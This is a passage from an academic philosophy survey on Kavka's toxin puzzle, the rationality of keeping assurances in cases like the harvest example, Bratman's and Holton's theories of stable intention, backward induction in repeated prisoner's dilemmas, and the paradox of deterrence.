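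Another way to connect the farmer's choices over time would be to treat her earlier and later selves as a team, like the players in Sugden's 2016 reading of constrained maximization. Sugden traces team reasoning to Hodgson. He notes that Gauthier disagreed with Hodgson and Thomas Schelling in 1975, holding that players can coordinate in games like the footballers' pass without departing from ordinary individual reasoning. But Sugden is writing about separate people, and Levy quotes a 1997 article in which Gauthier says that a rational agent will not view the connections within her own life as relations between persons. Gauthier would therefore probably not want to treat the farmer before the harvest and the farmer after it as a team.

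Levy also objects to Gauthier's argument from courses of action. Levy accepts that intending to drink and drinking is a better course than doing neither, but denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that he should judge an act in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative act, and not drinking is clearly better. So a rational course can contain an irrational act. To avoid this result, Gauthier would have to show that a rational course makes each of its acts rational, even when an alternative act has a better outcome, and Levy says Gauthier gives no explicit argument for this.

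Gauthier argues that judging each act separately is self-defeating. Levy considers a similar claim, that people do better overall by sticking to rational courses of action, and replies that this could be true even if some acts in those courses are irrational. This is a good reply if the rationality of an act doesn't depend on which ways of deliberating serve a person best. Gauthier thinks it does depend on this, so the parity principle assumes what he rejects. Levy also accuses Gauthier of inconsistency for acknowledging that rational irrationality is possible. But in the 1994 article Gauthier describes this as his opponent's view and concedes only that it is not formally inconsistent.

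Neither side has refuted the other. Levy thinks Gauthier has the burden of proof, which is reasonable for the toxin, since most people would find it very strange to make themselves ill for money they already have. This is less clearly reasonable in the harvest case, where fewer people would find it strange to return a neighbour's help. But people who see nothing strange in it may be thinking of fairness, or of what the farmer owes her neighbour, and Gauthier's theory is meant to work without either.

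### Revising one's aims

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's second theory has the same timing problem as his first. Once the farmer has her neighbour's help, her desires give her a reason to replace her intention to help with an intention to refuse.

Gauthier's test seems to rule out the farmer's new intention to refuse, because refusing is incompatible with her earlier assurance. But she adopted the test because it served her desires, and after the harvest a different way of deliberating would serve them better. MacIntosh doubts that anyone can avoid this problem while keeping their original desires.

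His solution, as in his earlier work, is for the farmer to change what she wants before she gives the assurance. Her desires would stay the same except in situations where she could get what she wanted only by committing herself to act against it. There, she would now prefer to keep the commitment. She could then give the unconditional assurance in the risky harvest case, because she would want to keep her word even if her luck was bad.

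In a 2013 article, MacIntosh also argues that no theory without such changes can be both coherent and fully successful by Gauthier's own standard. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make the farmer want to honour even unlucky assurances. Judged by her present desires, accepting would raise her expected payoff from 5 to 6.4, so she should accept under any theory on which people ought to promote their aims. MacIntosh argues that if the theory also forbids the resulting intention, it is contradictory, because it implies that she should not do anything that would produce that intention.

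Gauthier could reply that a theory can recommend visiting the hypnotist and still hold that the intention is irrational, just as Parfit recommends taking the drug without defending what the man does under its influence. And if the hypnotist changes the farmer's desires, the intention may no longer be irrational by Gauthier's test, because she would then apply the test with her new desires. So the contradiction appears only if it is always irrational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention, which Parfit and Levy deny.

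Most people don't have a hypnotist, and Kavka's billionaire forbids his guest to hire one. MacIntosh claims that a fully rational agent would not need one, because her desires would change automatically once she saw that the change would serve them. He compares this to how a rational person's beliefs respond to evidence and how she comes to want the means to her ends. He also describes how children might acquire moral aims. Parents can see what their children want, and give them approval and trust only when the children have come to care about fairness for its own sake. Children therefore have a self-interested reason to become less selfish, and MacIntosh thinks that they do.

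The comparison with evidence is not very convincing. Evidence that the vial contains lemonade supports the belief that it does, but a prize for wanting to drink the toxin doesn't make drinking it more appealing. Wanting the means to an end is also different, because once the farmer's own corn is harvested, helping is not a means to anything she wants. Only her *desire* to help was useful, and it has already had its effect. The example of children suggests that pressure from others can change people's aims, but over years of upbringing, not in the week before a harvest.

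MacIntosh also accepts the toxin argument's main premise, so on his view the farmer must have come to want to return her neighbour's help before she can sincerely say that she will.

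## When a rational agent should stick to a plan

MacIntosh and Gauthier disagree about whether the farmer should revise her intention once her neighbour has helped her. The underlying question, which arises for anyone who makes plans, is when it is rational to reconsider a settled intention.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1998) gives two reasons why people need plans that mostly stay settled. First, they have limited time and attention for reasoning, so they can't keep starting from scratch. Second, they need to predict their own actions in order to coordinate with other people and organize their own activities over time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasizes that people often keep to their intentions out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider.

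It is easy to see why someone should change her plans when she learns something new. The case is harder when nothing unexpected happens and she knew from the start that she would want to abandon her plan when the time came. Hinchman (2017) describes the puzzle in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. Forming an intention seems to make it rational to follow through, even when the agent would abandon the intention if she reconsidered. But she is the one who has to act, and it is hard to see why her view at that moment shouldn't settle what is rational for her.

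### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In Bratman's example of temptation, Ann loves beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. After the first beer she prefers a second one to the book, and after dinner she goes back to her original preference. She knows all this in advance.

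Suppose that before and after dinner, Ann values an evening with one beer and the book at 10, the book without any beer at 8, and two beers without the book at 6. (These numbers are invented.) If she is *myopic*, she plans to have one beer, ignoring that she will want another, so she drinks two and gets 6. If she makes a *sophisticated* choice, she plans only what she will later want to do. She foresees that one beer will lead to two, so she buys none and gets 8. If she makes a *resolute* choice, she adopts the best plan and carries it out, even though she would choose a second beer if she decided afresh at dinner. She has one beer, reads her book and gets 10.

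McClennen defended resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent can still drop a plan if she learns something she had not anticipated or if her basic values change. McClennen argued on pragmatic grounds that resolute agents do better by their own standards. Ann's plan gains her 2 points over the sophisticated plan by her own ranking, without requiring her to care about anything new. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) makes a similar observation about someone who plans to stream one episode of a TV show during a coffee break and then wants to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she resists, provided she can do so without a burdensome method of committing herself.

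McClennen also considers agents whose preferences expose them to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with what she started with. A sophisticated agent can foresee this and refuse the first swap. McClennen argues that whenever sophisticated agents can avoid being exploited, resolute agents can too, and they give up less to do so.

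The same argument supports returning help and drinking the toxin. If her neighbour can read her perfectly, a sophisticated farmer harvests alone and gets 1, while a resolute farmer exchanges help and gets 3. A resolute recipient of the billionaire's offer gets a million dollars and is ill for a day, while a sophisticated one gets nothing. McClennen accepts that resolute agents should drink the toxin, and Rudy-Hiller lists him with Gauthier as the most prominent opponents of the view that ordinary rational agents cannot form the intention to drink it just by deciding to. According to Levy, McClennen regards the choice as a "coordination problem" within one person.

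McClennen's argument has the same gap as Gauthier's argument from courses of action, because a plan with a better outcome may still end in a step that is not rational to take.

McClennen tries to fill the gap with a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Tonight's self would win the million, and tomorrow's self would drink the toxin in return for a share of it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does. The earlier self is gone by the time the later self acts, so it can't respond if the later self doesn't drink. The farmer's neighbour, by contrast, will still be around when she decides whether to help him, although he can't do much about her decision once she has left for Florida.

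### The linking principle and the no-regret condition

Bratman looks for a theory that allows Ann to stop at one beer but doesn't require anyone to drink toxin for no benefit. He starts with the linking principle, that one should not form an intention one expects to have good reason to abandon when the time comes. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, quotes Bratman's exact version, which applies to an agent who deliberates, rationally decides to do something later if a certain condition holds, and expects that she will then have rational control over whether she does it. Such an agent will not suppose, when she decides, that if the condition holds she should rationally give up her intention and do something else.

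These qualifications exclude some of the tricks from earlier cases. Someone who gets an intention from a hypnotist has not settled on it by deliberating, and someone strapped to Gauthier's couch has no control over what she swallows. But the principle applies to the farmer, who intends to help if her neighbour helps her and expects to be free to go home instead.

According to what Bratman calls the standard view, whether an act is rational depends on how the agent ranks her options when she acts. Someone who accepts both this view and the linking principle must be sophisticated. Ann expects that at dinner she will rank the second beer above the book. By the standard view, she should then abandon a plan to have only one beer, so by the linking principle she can't rationally adopt that plan beforehand. The toxin argument works the same way. McClennen's resolute agent keeps the linking principle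 but rejects the standard view, because she acts on the ranking she had when she made the plan.

Bratman objects that resolute choice overlooks the fact that agents are "temporally and causally located". It seems strange for Kavka's character to drink as if she could still affect the payment. Holton similarly worries that strong forms of resolution leave the agent too little to do when she acts, making her more like a machine that can't depart from its plan.

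Bratman's own solution is to keep the linking principle and to amend the standard view with a no-regret condition. When an agent's present ranking goes against her plan, she should, other things being equal, still stick to it if

- she would be glad at the plan's end to have stuck to it, and
- she would regret it at the plan's end if she had not.

Ann meets both parts of the condition. When she is reading, she will be glad if she stopped at one beer and sorry if she had another. So she should stop at one, and because she can foresee this, she can rationally plan to.

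Kavka's character meets neither part. She would regret drinking and would not regret leaving the vial alone, so she should not drink. Since she can foresee this tonight, the linking principle implies that she cannot rationally settle on drinking, however much the intention is worth. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, instead reads Bratman as recommending that an ideally rational planner form the intention and abandon it once she has been paid, but the linking principle rules out such a plan.

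She might be glad that she formed the intention, since it would have made her rich. But to meet the no-regret condition, she would have to be glad that she *kept* to it. Gauthier's test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one, whereas Bratman's condition compares keeping it with breaking it. This is why Gauthier can recommend drinking the toxin and Bratman can't, even though both think that a rational agent intends only what it would be rational to do.

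Bratman's no-regret condition implies that the farmer should refuse to return her neighbour's help, if the payoffs include everything she will ever care about in the matter. Looking back from Florida, she will be glad that she gave him an assurance, because it saved her harvest. But if she helped him, she will have 3 when she could have had 5, and she will wish that she had gone home. She can foresee this, so by the linking principle she cannot sincerely assure him that she will help. Bratman's theory allows for willpower but does not defeat the toxin argument against cooperation.

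Bratman replied to Gauthier in *The Interplay of Intention and Reason* (2013). His 2017 chapter still includes a requirement much like the linking principle. He writes that someone who plans rationally at least implicitly supposes that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes.

### Why later regret should count

At dinner, Ann might ask why she should care what she will think at ten o'clock. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, answers this question for a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil her work after dinner.

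He argues first that planning is useful only if plans have some stability, which supports a presumption in favour of following them even when one reconsiders. This presumption only places the burden of proof on whatever challenges the plan. It is not an extra reason to follow the plan, because then people could create reasons just by deciding to do things. Normally a clear preference for another option meets this burden, and insisting on the plan anyway would be "policy worship". But a planner usually identifies with how she will see things later. If she knows that she would regret acting on her present preference, that preference no longer justifies abandoning the plan.

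If someone has somehow formed the intention to drink the toxin, there may also be a presumption in favour of drinking it. But her wish to avoid a day of pain is a strong enough reason to override that presumption, and nothing undermines that reason, because she won't regret acting on it.

Bratman's second argument concerns which of a person's attitudes represent where she stands. He thinks that valuing something normally means having a policy of treating it as a reason. At dinner, the diner values a second glass *just this once*, an attitude that guides only her reasoning at that moment. Her one-glass policy organizes her thought and action over many evenings, so it has a stronger claim to represent where she stands. The argument doesn't seem to apply to the farmer's preference for saving herself a day's work. All along, she would have liked to receive help without returning it, so this preference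 is not a momentary departure from her settled outlook.

Holton doubts that the no-regret condition covers every case in which people should persist. In his example, Yuri has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows commitment to whichever woman he is with but keeps seeing both, so everyone's trust is breaking down. It would clearly be rational for him to stay committed to one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret ending up with either woman, and if he is discontented, he will regret it whichever he ends up with, so he doesn't meet both parts of the condition in either case. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, also offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that the condition should concern whether a person can trust herself.

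If Holton is right about Yuri, the farmer's failure to meet the no-regret condition doesn't by itself show that she should go home. But Yuri has plenty of ordinary reasons to settle down, since he will go on living with the consequences. His example doesn't show that someone who will get nothing more from an arrangement has a reason to stick to it.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton distinguishes two ways of sticking to a resolution. A person might reconsider it, conclude that it would be rational to revise it, and keep it anyway, which Holton thinks is irrational. Or she might not reconsider it at all, even though she would have thought it rational to revise it if she had. Holton thinks this can be perfectly rational.

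He also divides the linking principle into a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, I should not form an intention if I believe that I should later reconsider and revise it. Under the strong version, I should not form one if I believe that I should revise it *if* I reconsidered it. The strong version follows from the weak one only if I should always reconsider an intention when I expect that doing so would lead me to revise it.

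In his counterexample to the strong version, a defender is protecting a ship from an attacker that her instruments place somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. She could wait, calculate the exact position and respond with a single missile. But she expects further attacks that will need her attention, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment. If she reconsidered then, she would find the exact position and revise her plan. It is still sensible for her to form the intention and not reconsider it, because the barrage uses more missiles but saves her time.

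This lets the farmer avoid the toxin argument. She may know that she would refuse to help if she reconsidered on the day, but if it is rational for her not to reconsider, the weak linking principle lets her intend to help, and so she can give a sincere assurance.

It is less clear why it would be rational for the farmer not to reconsider. The defender of the ship saves time by not calculating, but the farmer already knows how the comparison will come out, so she would save none. Holton answers by considering how people would raise children in a world with many toxin cases. Presumably they would teach them to form such intentions and carry them out without a second thought. Perhaps people as they are can't form the toxin intention, but Holton says this doesn't show that forming it would be irrational. In the actual world, parents teach children not to reopen the question of what to do once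 they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. Holton thinks this may be a central moral skill.

Parfit could object that such training is useful but the acts it produces may still be irrational. Holton's distinction makes this objection harder to defend, because it plainly isn't always irrational to leave a question closed when one could reopen it. The distinction also fits the harvest case better than the toxin case, since only in the harvest case does someone, the neighbour, rely on the other person's word.

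### What the intention would have to add

Mintoff (1996) extends Bratman's theory to argue that it can be rational to act on cooperative intentions that one formed rationally. He wants to avoid defending either drinking the toxin or retaliating catastrophically after deterrence has failed.

Gauthier's test already excludes the retaliation, because someone whose threat has failed is normally worse off for having made it. But it does not exclude drinking the toxin. A theory that excludes drinking but allows cooperation therefore needs another way to distinguish them. One possibility is the social role that Bratman gives to plans. The farmer's intention to return help lets two people coordinate their work, which the intention to drink the toxin does not do. But it is hard to explain why this should matter to a farmer who only wants to get her own corn in.

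Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, gives an example similar to the harvest case. Someone receives thirty dollars now for agreeing to mow a lawn while its owner is away for the next ten weeks. Before she agreed, mowing it wasn't worth the effort. Afterwards, people would not normally call her irrational for mowing it because she intended to. Mintoff distinguishes four explanations of how her intention could make this difference:

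- *Reduction*: the intention consists of desires or preferences (perhaps with beliefs), so in forming it she comes to want to mow the lawn.
- *Commitment*: the intention is a reason of its own kind, as Mintoff takes Gauthier to think.
- *Constraint*: the intention leaves her unable to do, or to choose, anything else.
- *Indirection*: the intention makes mowing at least as attractive as the alternatives, for example because she wants a reputation for steadfastness.

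Mintoff rejects the first and argues that various versions of the last two also fail. Sobel had suggested that a person might keep herself from answering the door by doing "all in her head" what she could do by handcuffing herself to the stove. Mintoff replies that this mental handcuff would not be an intention, because the person might still want above all to open the door, would be unable to reconsider, and would not reason from the handcuff to further steps, as people do from their intentions.

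This leaves the commitment account, which Mintoff thinks deserves closer examination. Sobel is much less sympathetic and says that for an intention to make an act rational would be like magic. The lawn example doesn't isolate the effect of the intention, because the owner has paid for the mowing and is counting on it. Someone could think those reasons make it rational to mow the lawn and still think it irrational to drink the toxin.

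Another example, which Mintoff takes from Sobel, has no such complication. Someone offers an agent a nickel now for intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and doesn't care whether the agent actually hands it over. Mintoff finds it uncontroversial that a rational agent could form this intention and that handing over the pencil would then be rational. The example has the structure of the toxin puzzle, but Levy's version of Kavka's argument requires a *substantial* reason against the act, and handing over a pencil is only a slight bother. So the example may show only that intentions can settle what to do when little is at stake.

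### Three cases compared

The table shows how four of these views apply to the three cases. The farmer has given an assurance but not a promise, and her preferences stay the same before, during and after the harvest.

| | Drinking the toxin | Stopping at one beer | Returning help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | She does not intend to drink | She does not plan to stop at one, and avoids beer if she can | She does not intend to help |
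| Resolute choice | She intends to drink and does | She stops at one | She intends to help and does |
| Bratman's no-regret condition | She should not drink, so she cannot rationally intend to | She should stop at one | She should refuse, so she cannot rationally intend to help |
| Holton's rule of not reconsidering | Drinking may be rational, if she can form the intention | She can rationally stop at one without reconsidering | She can rationally help without reconsidering |

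All of these views except sophisticated choice support Ann in stopping at one beer. Her case is easier to defend than the farmer's because she prefers one beer and the book before dinner and again afterwards, and prefers a second beer only briefly in between. The farmer's ranking never changes. Before the harvest, on the day she owes her neighbour help, and in Florida, she would most like to have been helped without helping in return. A theory can defend Ann by discounting a passing preference, but to defend the farmer it must count acting against a lasting preference as rational.

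Stopping at one beer also lets Ann enjoy her book, which she values. Even on Kavka's account of intention, this is a reason for the act itself, so she can base her plan on it. But the farmer gains nothing she values by returning help, since her own corn is already harvested.

But people who break their word are often more like Ann than like this farmer. Suppose the farmer does care about her neighbour, but on the hot afternoon when she is due to help in his field, she would much rather stay at home. If she did stay at home, by the next week she would be ashamed of having let him down. A single set of payoffs can't represent this change in her preferences. She meets the no-regret condition, so on Bratman's theory she should help, and she can sincerely say beforehand that she will. The toxin argument doesn't apply to her, although an observer who saw only her preferences that afternoon might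 think it did.

Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, describes another kind of temptation, which he thinks Bratman and Holton overlook, in which people violate a decision without revising it. For example, a man who has decided to spend the morning writing goes out for coffee, reformats his bibliography and stares at his bookshelf, while believing that he is getting his writing done. This can happen because a decision often doesn't settle exactly what one must do to keep it. Holton's advice not to reopen the question doesn't protect against this kind of temptation.

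Someone who intends to drink a vial of toxin has little room to do only part of it, but someone who intends to help with a harvest has much more. The farmer might arrive late, take a long lunch and leave before the last rows are harvested, without ever deciding to break her word.

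## Repeated dilemmas, the last round and threats to punish

The farmer who is moving to Florida will never deal with her neighbour again. Most people who exchange help expect to meet again, and Hume thought this was why they return the help. The theory of repeated games makes his idea precise, but it also implies that people who know which meeting will be their last face the same problem as the farmer.

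### When there may always be another round

Suppose Rose and Bill play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the probability that they will play another is *d*. Bill cooperates until Rose defects, then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy "grim".

If Rose defects now, she gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. But in every later round she will get 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. So cooperating does at least as well on average if the expected number of later rounds, *d*/(1 − *d*), is at least 1, which is true when *d* is at least one half. The result is the same if the game is certain to continue but Rose values each round's points at only *d* times those of the round before.

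| Probability of another round | Rose always cooperates | Rose defects from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

If another round is likely enough, Rose has an ordinary reason to cooperate. She can foresee that she will have the same reason in the next round, so the toxin argument doesn't apply to her, and she can sincerely tell Bill that she will cooperate then.

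Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Bill always defects, Rose can do no better than to always defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "folk theorem" under which players can settle into a stable pattern with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all. The game theorist Ken Binmore treats morality as a device for choosing among these patterns. In *The Social Contract, The Game of Life*, Skyrms (2022) finds three viable approaches to games that must end at some point, and they affect Binmore's view differently.

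### A known last round

Now suppose Rose and Bill know that they will play exactly ten rounds. If they cooperate throughout, each gets 30. But if Bill is playing grim, Rose can get 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, and Bill will have no later round in which to punish her. She knows from the start that in the tenth round she will be like the farmer whose corn is already in. If the toxin argument is sound, she can sincerely promise at most nine rounds of cooperation.

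Bill can work this out and defect earlier himself. The table assumes that once either player has defected, both defect until the end.

| Bill will first defect in | Rose does best to first defect in | She then gets | If she waited as long as Bill, she would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| no round | round 10 | 32 | 30 |
| round 10 | round 9 | 30 | 28 |
| round 9 | round 8 | 28 | 26 |
| round 2 | round 1 | 14 | 12 |
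| round 1 | round 1 | 10 | 10 |

Each player gains 2 points by defecting one round before the other, until neither cooperates at all.

Backward induction gives the same result, starting from the last round. In round 10, nothing either player does can affect a later round, so both defect. In round 9, they know they will both defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating in round 9 would gain them nothing later, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1.

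Rose and Bill might try to stop this by sincerely assuring each other before they begin that they will cooperate in all ten rounds. According to the toxin argument, they cannot give this assurance sincerely, because neither could intend to cooperate in round 10. Gauthier could allow it, because Rose gets 30 by keeping the assurance to the end and would have got 10 if neither had given one. By his test, she should therefore cooperate even in the last round. So if Rose and Bill can recognize each other's sincerity, whether they can cooperate in all ten rounds depends on how the dispute over a single harvest is resolved.

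The effect is more striking in a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Sobel. Two players take turns removing one or two bills from a stack of 100 one-dollar bills, and keep what they take. The game ends when someone takes two bills or the stack runs out. If both players always take one, each ends up with $50. But backward induction implies that the first player should take two bills immediately, which ends the game with $98 still in the stack.

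### What to believe after an unexpected move

Suppose Rose cooperates in the first round, which no rational player would do according to backward induction. If Bill concludes that she isn't rational, or that she doesn't think he is, he can no longer be sure that she will defect in round 10, which is the assumption the induction starts from.

In 1989, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued that the players are not justified in believing that they will be rational in later rounds, which the induction needs them to believe. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, the players are still supposed to predict that both will defect next, although neither has defected yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar criticism by Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others.

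Some critics go further and claim that the assumptions behind backward induction are self-defeating. Rose may be able to work out that if she makes certain "irrational" moves, Bill's rational response will be to cooperate with her in almost every round. The assumptions then imply both that she should always defect and that she would do better if she didn't.

In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), Sobel defends the induction. He thinks the critics have read its assumptions in the wrong grammatical mood. If Bill learns that Rose *has* cooperated, he may well doubt that she is rational. But he can still hold that if she *were* to cooperate in round 1, she would be rational in round 2. Similarly, someone might be confident that a driver would still be careful if she were to run a red light, yet doubt that she is careful after seeing her run one. Sobel's assumptions are of the "were to" kind,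 and they restore the argument for ideally rational and well-informed players. He stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones.

Another defence, *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999), relies on a weaker assumption. The players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they do not believe that they *won't* be. This could answer Pettit and Sugden's objection at the start of the game, before anyone has done anything surprising. It helps Bill less once Rose has cooperated several times in a row.

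### A small doubt about the other player

In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson kept the rational players and the known last round, but gave the players a small doubt about each other. The following simplified calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates how much difference a doubt can make.

Suppose Rose thinks there is a probability *p* that Bill is a steady reciprocator, who cooperates in every round until she defects. To be cautious, she assumes that otherwise he will defect from the start. She could cooperate in the first round to find out which he is. If he is a reciprocator, she can cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, for a total of 32. If he isn't, she gets 0 in the first round and then defects, getting 1 in each of the other nine. Her expected total is 32*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + 23*p*. If she defects throughout, she gets 14 from a reciprocator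 and 10 otherwise, for an expected total of 10 + 4*p*. Cooperating in the first round is better when *p* is greater than 1/19, a little over 5 percent. In a game of 100 rounds, this threshold falls to 1/199, about half of one percent.

A rational Bill can exploit this. Against a Rose who is willing to cooperate for nine rounds, he gets 14 if he defects at once, but 30 if he acts like a reciprocator for eight rounds and defects in the ninth. So he has an ordinary reason to cooperate early on, and Rose learns less about him from his cooperation than she had hoped. Towards the end of the game, each will try to defect first. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Rose could be certain Bill is rational and still cooperate, if she thought he might believe she doubted his rationality.

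This explains much cooperation without contradicting the toxin argument. Neither player intends to cooperate in round 10, and the rational Bill benefits from Rose's uncertainty about how he reasons. A perfect brain scanner would remove that uncertainty.

### How people and programs play

People do not defect from the start, although backward induction implies that they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they play long games of known length much as they play games of indefinite length, except in the final few rounds. They also rarely take two bills at the first opportunity in games like Sobel's. The late change in behaviour suggests that many players understand what a last round means, but their earlier cooperation could come from calculation, doubts about the other player or a wish to be fair.

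One way to separate these motives is to replace the other player with a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play indefinitely repeated dilemmas against robots that they knew were playing grim. The participants therefore had no doubts about their opponent's strategy and no other person to treat fairly. The researchers varied the probability of another round so that cooperating was only sometimes worthwhile, which let them distinguish optimal play from strategic mistakes and from a bias towards or against cooperation.

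The best-known evidence about strategies for repeated dilemmas comes from computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a random player hundreds of times. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Tit for tat won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first. Axelrod then calculated how the programs would have scored against different mixes of opponents in several hypothetical tournaments, and tit for tat came first in all but one.

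These results depend on the opponents. Defecting every time would be best against programs that ignore earlier moves. The tournaments also do not answer the toxin argument, because a program carries out its instructions in every round, while Rose has to decide again each time.

### Kavka's upper bound and Hobbes's Foole

Kavka argued in his 1983 paper on Hobbes, and again in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), that backward induction does not require players to know exactly which round will be the last, as they do in the ten-round game but people seldom do in life. The players need only know some number of rounds that the game cannot exceed. If they reached that round, they would know it was the last and would defect. In the round before it, they would expect that defection and so would defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present.

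The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a shopkeeper, Jones, and a customer, Smith. Jones can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so both can be certain they will have fewer than a trillion transactions. By Kavka's argument, they should already be cheating each other.

The flaw seems to be in what Smith and Jones are supposed to know. They can name a date by which their dealings will certainly be over, but not the latest date on which they might still deal with each other. On the day before that latest date, they would have to know that at most one day remained. Standard models give the players this knowledge by assuming they know from the start how likely the game is to continue after each round. Becker and Cudd pointed out that, with this assumption, the induction doesn't even need an upper bound on the number of rounds. It can start from the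 point after which the expected number of further rounds stays too low to make cooperation worthwhile. But Smith and Jones would have to calculate exactly which day that is, and each would have to expect the other to have done the same.

Kavka made his argument on behalf of the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it is sometimes against reason to keep an agreement. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, explains that the Foole means agreements the other side has already carried out. The Foole has his benefit by then, so he sees no reason to do his part. The farmer is in the same position once her neighbour has helped her.

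In his 1986 book, Kavka distinguished *offensive* violations, where someone breaks an agreement to exploit a party who keeps it, from *defensive* violations, where someone breaks it because they expect the other party to. Hobbes's reply to the Foole relies on this difference. Someone who commits an offensive violation gives everyone else a reason for defensive violations against him. They will exclude him from their agreements, and he can't count on them not noticing what he did. Kavka's upper bound threatens this reply, because the prospect of exclusion is no deterrent in the last round and, if the induction works, no deterrent in earlier rounds either.

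Brian Skyrms answered in "The Shadow of the Future", a chapter in a 1998 collection of essays for Kavka. In a passage that Vanderschraaf quotes, he distinguishes a society of rational, self-interested people from one in which everybody's rational self-interest is "continuing common knowledge". Skyrms finds the Foole's analysis compelling for the second kind of society, where everyone knows that everyone is rational and self-interested, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, and nobody comes to doubt this after a surprising move. In the first kind, people may be just as rational but less sure of each other, and the prospect of future dealings can keep them honest. How it does so depends on what they are unsure of.

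Skyrms's distinction also applies to the toxin argument. In the harvest case, the neighbour stays at home because he is certain that the farmer is rational and that a rational person would refuse. Real neighbours are not certain of this. But uncertainty helps repeated cooperation by giving people a reason to protect their reputations, and the farmer lacks that reason because she is leaving and will no longer need hers.

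Vanderschraaf considers an even harder case, an "Invisible Foole" who can exploit people without their finding out who did it. He suggests two things that might deter such a person. The Invisible Foole might worry about losing his ability to stay hidden. Or, if there is enough anonymous cheating, people might stop keeping agreements with anyone, which would punish him too.

### The paradox of deterrence

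Rose cooperates with Bill because she expects him to punish her if she doesn't. His readiness to punish her is also an intention, and would be of little use to him if he could not rationally carry it out. Kavka examined this kind of intention in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), five years before the toxin puzzle.

Kroon's *Just Imagine* presents the paradox of a country that can best prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to destroy much of the attacker's population in return. If the country's survival is a worthy goal, forming this intention seems both rational and right. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only cause more deaths. A rational and moral leader can see this, and so seems unable to form the intention that would protect her country.

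Kavka concluded that the rationality and morality of an action can differ from those of the agent. Forming the intention may be rational and moral, but a fully rational and moral person can't do it. This conflicts with what Kavka named the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, states the principle as the view that it is wrong to form an intention to do something that would be wrong. Critics of nuclear deterrence have relied on it to condemn threats of retaliation even when the threats would keep the peace.

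The paradox doesn't need nuclear weapons. Kroon describes a woman who wants her partner to stop cheating on her. She would be worse off if she left him, even if he went on cheating, but a sincere threat to leave would very probably make him stop. Three claims about her seem plausible:

- She is rational, so she will do whatever is the rational thing to do.
- The rational thing to do is to form the intention to leave him if he cheats again.
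- If he did cheat again, the balance of reasons would be against leaving him.

The claims look inconsistent if she can form the intention only by concluding that leaving would then be the better choice. Kavka would give up the first claim. Kroon keeps all three and argues that she can form the intention by constructing it in her imagination beforehand, in a way that also makes it rational to carry out. He compares this to resolving to bungee jump, and thinks the same account lets a rational person intend to drink the toxin. The comparison is imperfect because someone who resolves to jump may want to have overcome her fear, while the toxin drinker has already been paid and has nothing left to achieve.

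### Why Gauthier stopped defending deterrence

Gauthier had defended the rationality of deterrence more than once, but in his 1994 article he withdraws the defence, with some embarrassment. In his example, two farmers live on a long lane. The one nearer the road shares the work of maintaining her part of the lane with her neighbour further along. The neighbour proposes to stop helping, because he knows she will need to keep the lane open for herself anyway. She replies that if he stops, she will stop too.

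Suppose the lane is worth 3 to each of them if they share the work. If she does all the work, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If nobody does it, both get 0. Without a threat, he will stop helping and she will get 1. If a sincere threat has an 80 percent chance of working, and she would carry it out if it failed, her expected payoff is 2.4, so making the threat looks like a good idea.

But if he stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her with 0, whereas she would have had 1 if she had never made it. By Gauthier's test the threat has proved foolish, so she should go on maintaining the lane. She can foresee this, so she can't sincerely threaten him. An assurance is different because the person who gives it has to act only if it has worked, while a threat has to be carried out only if it has failed.

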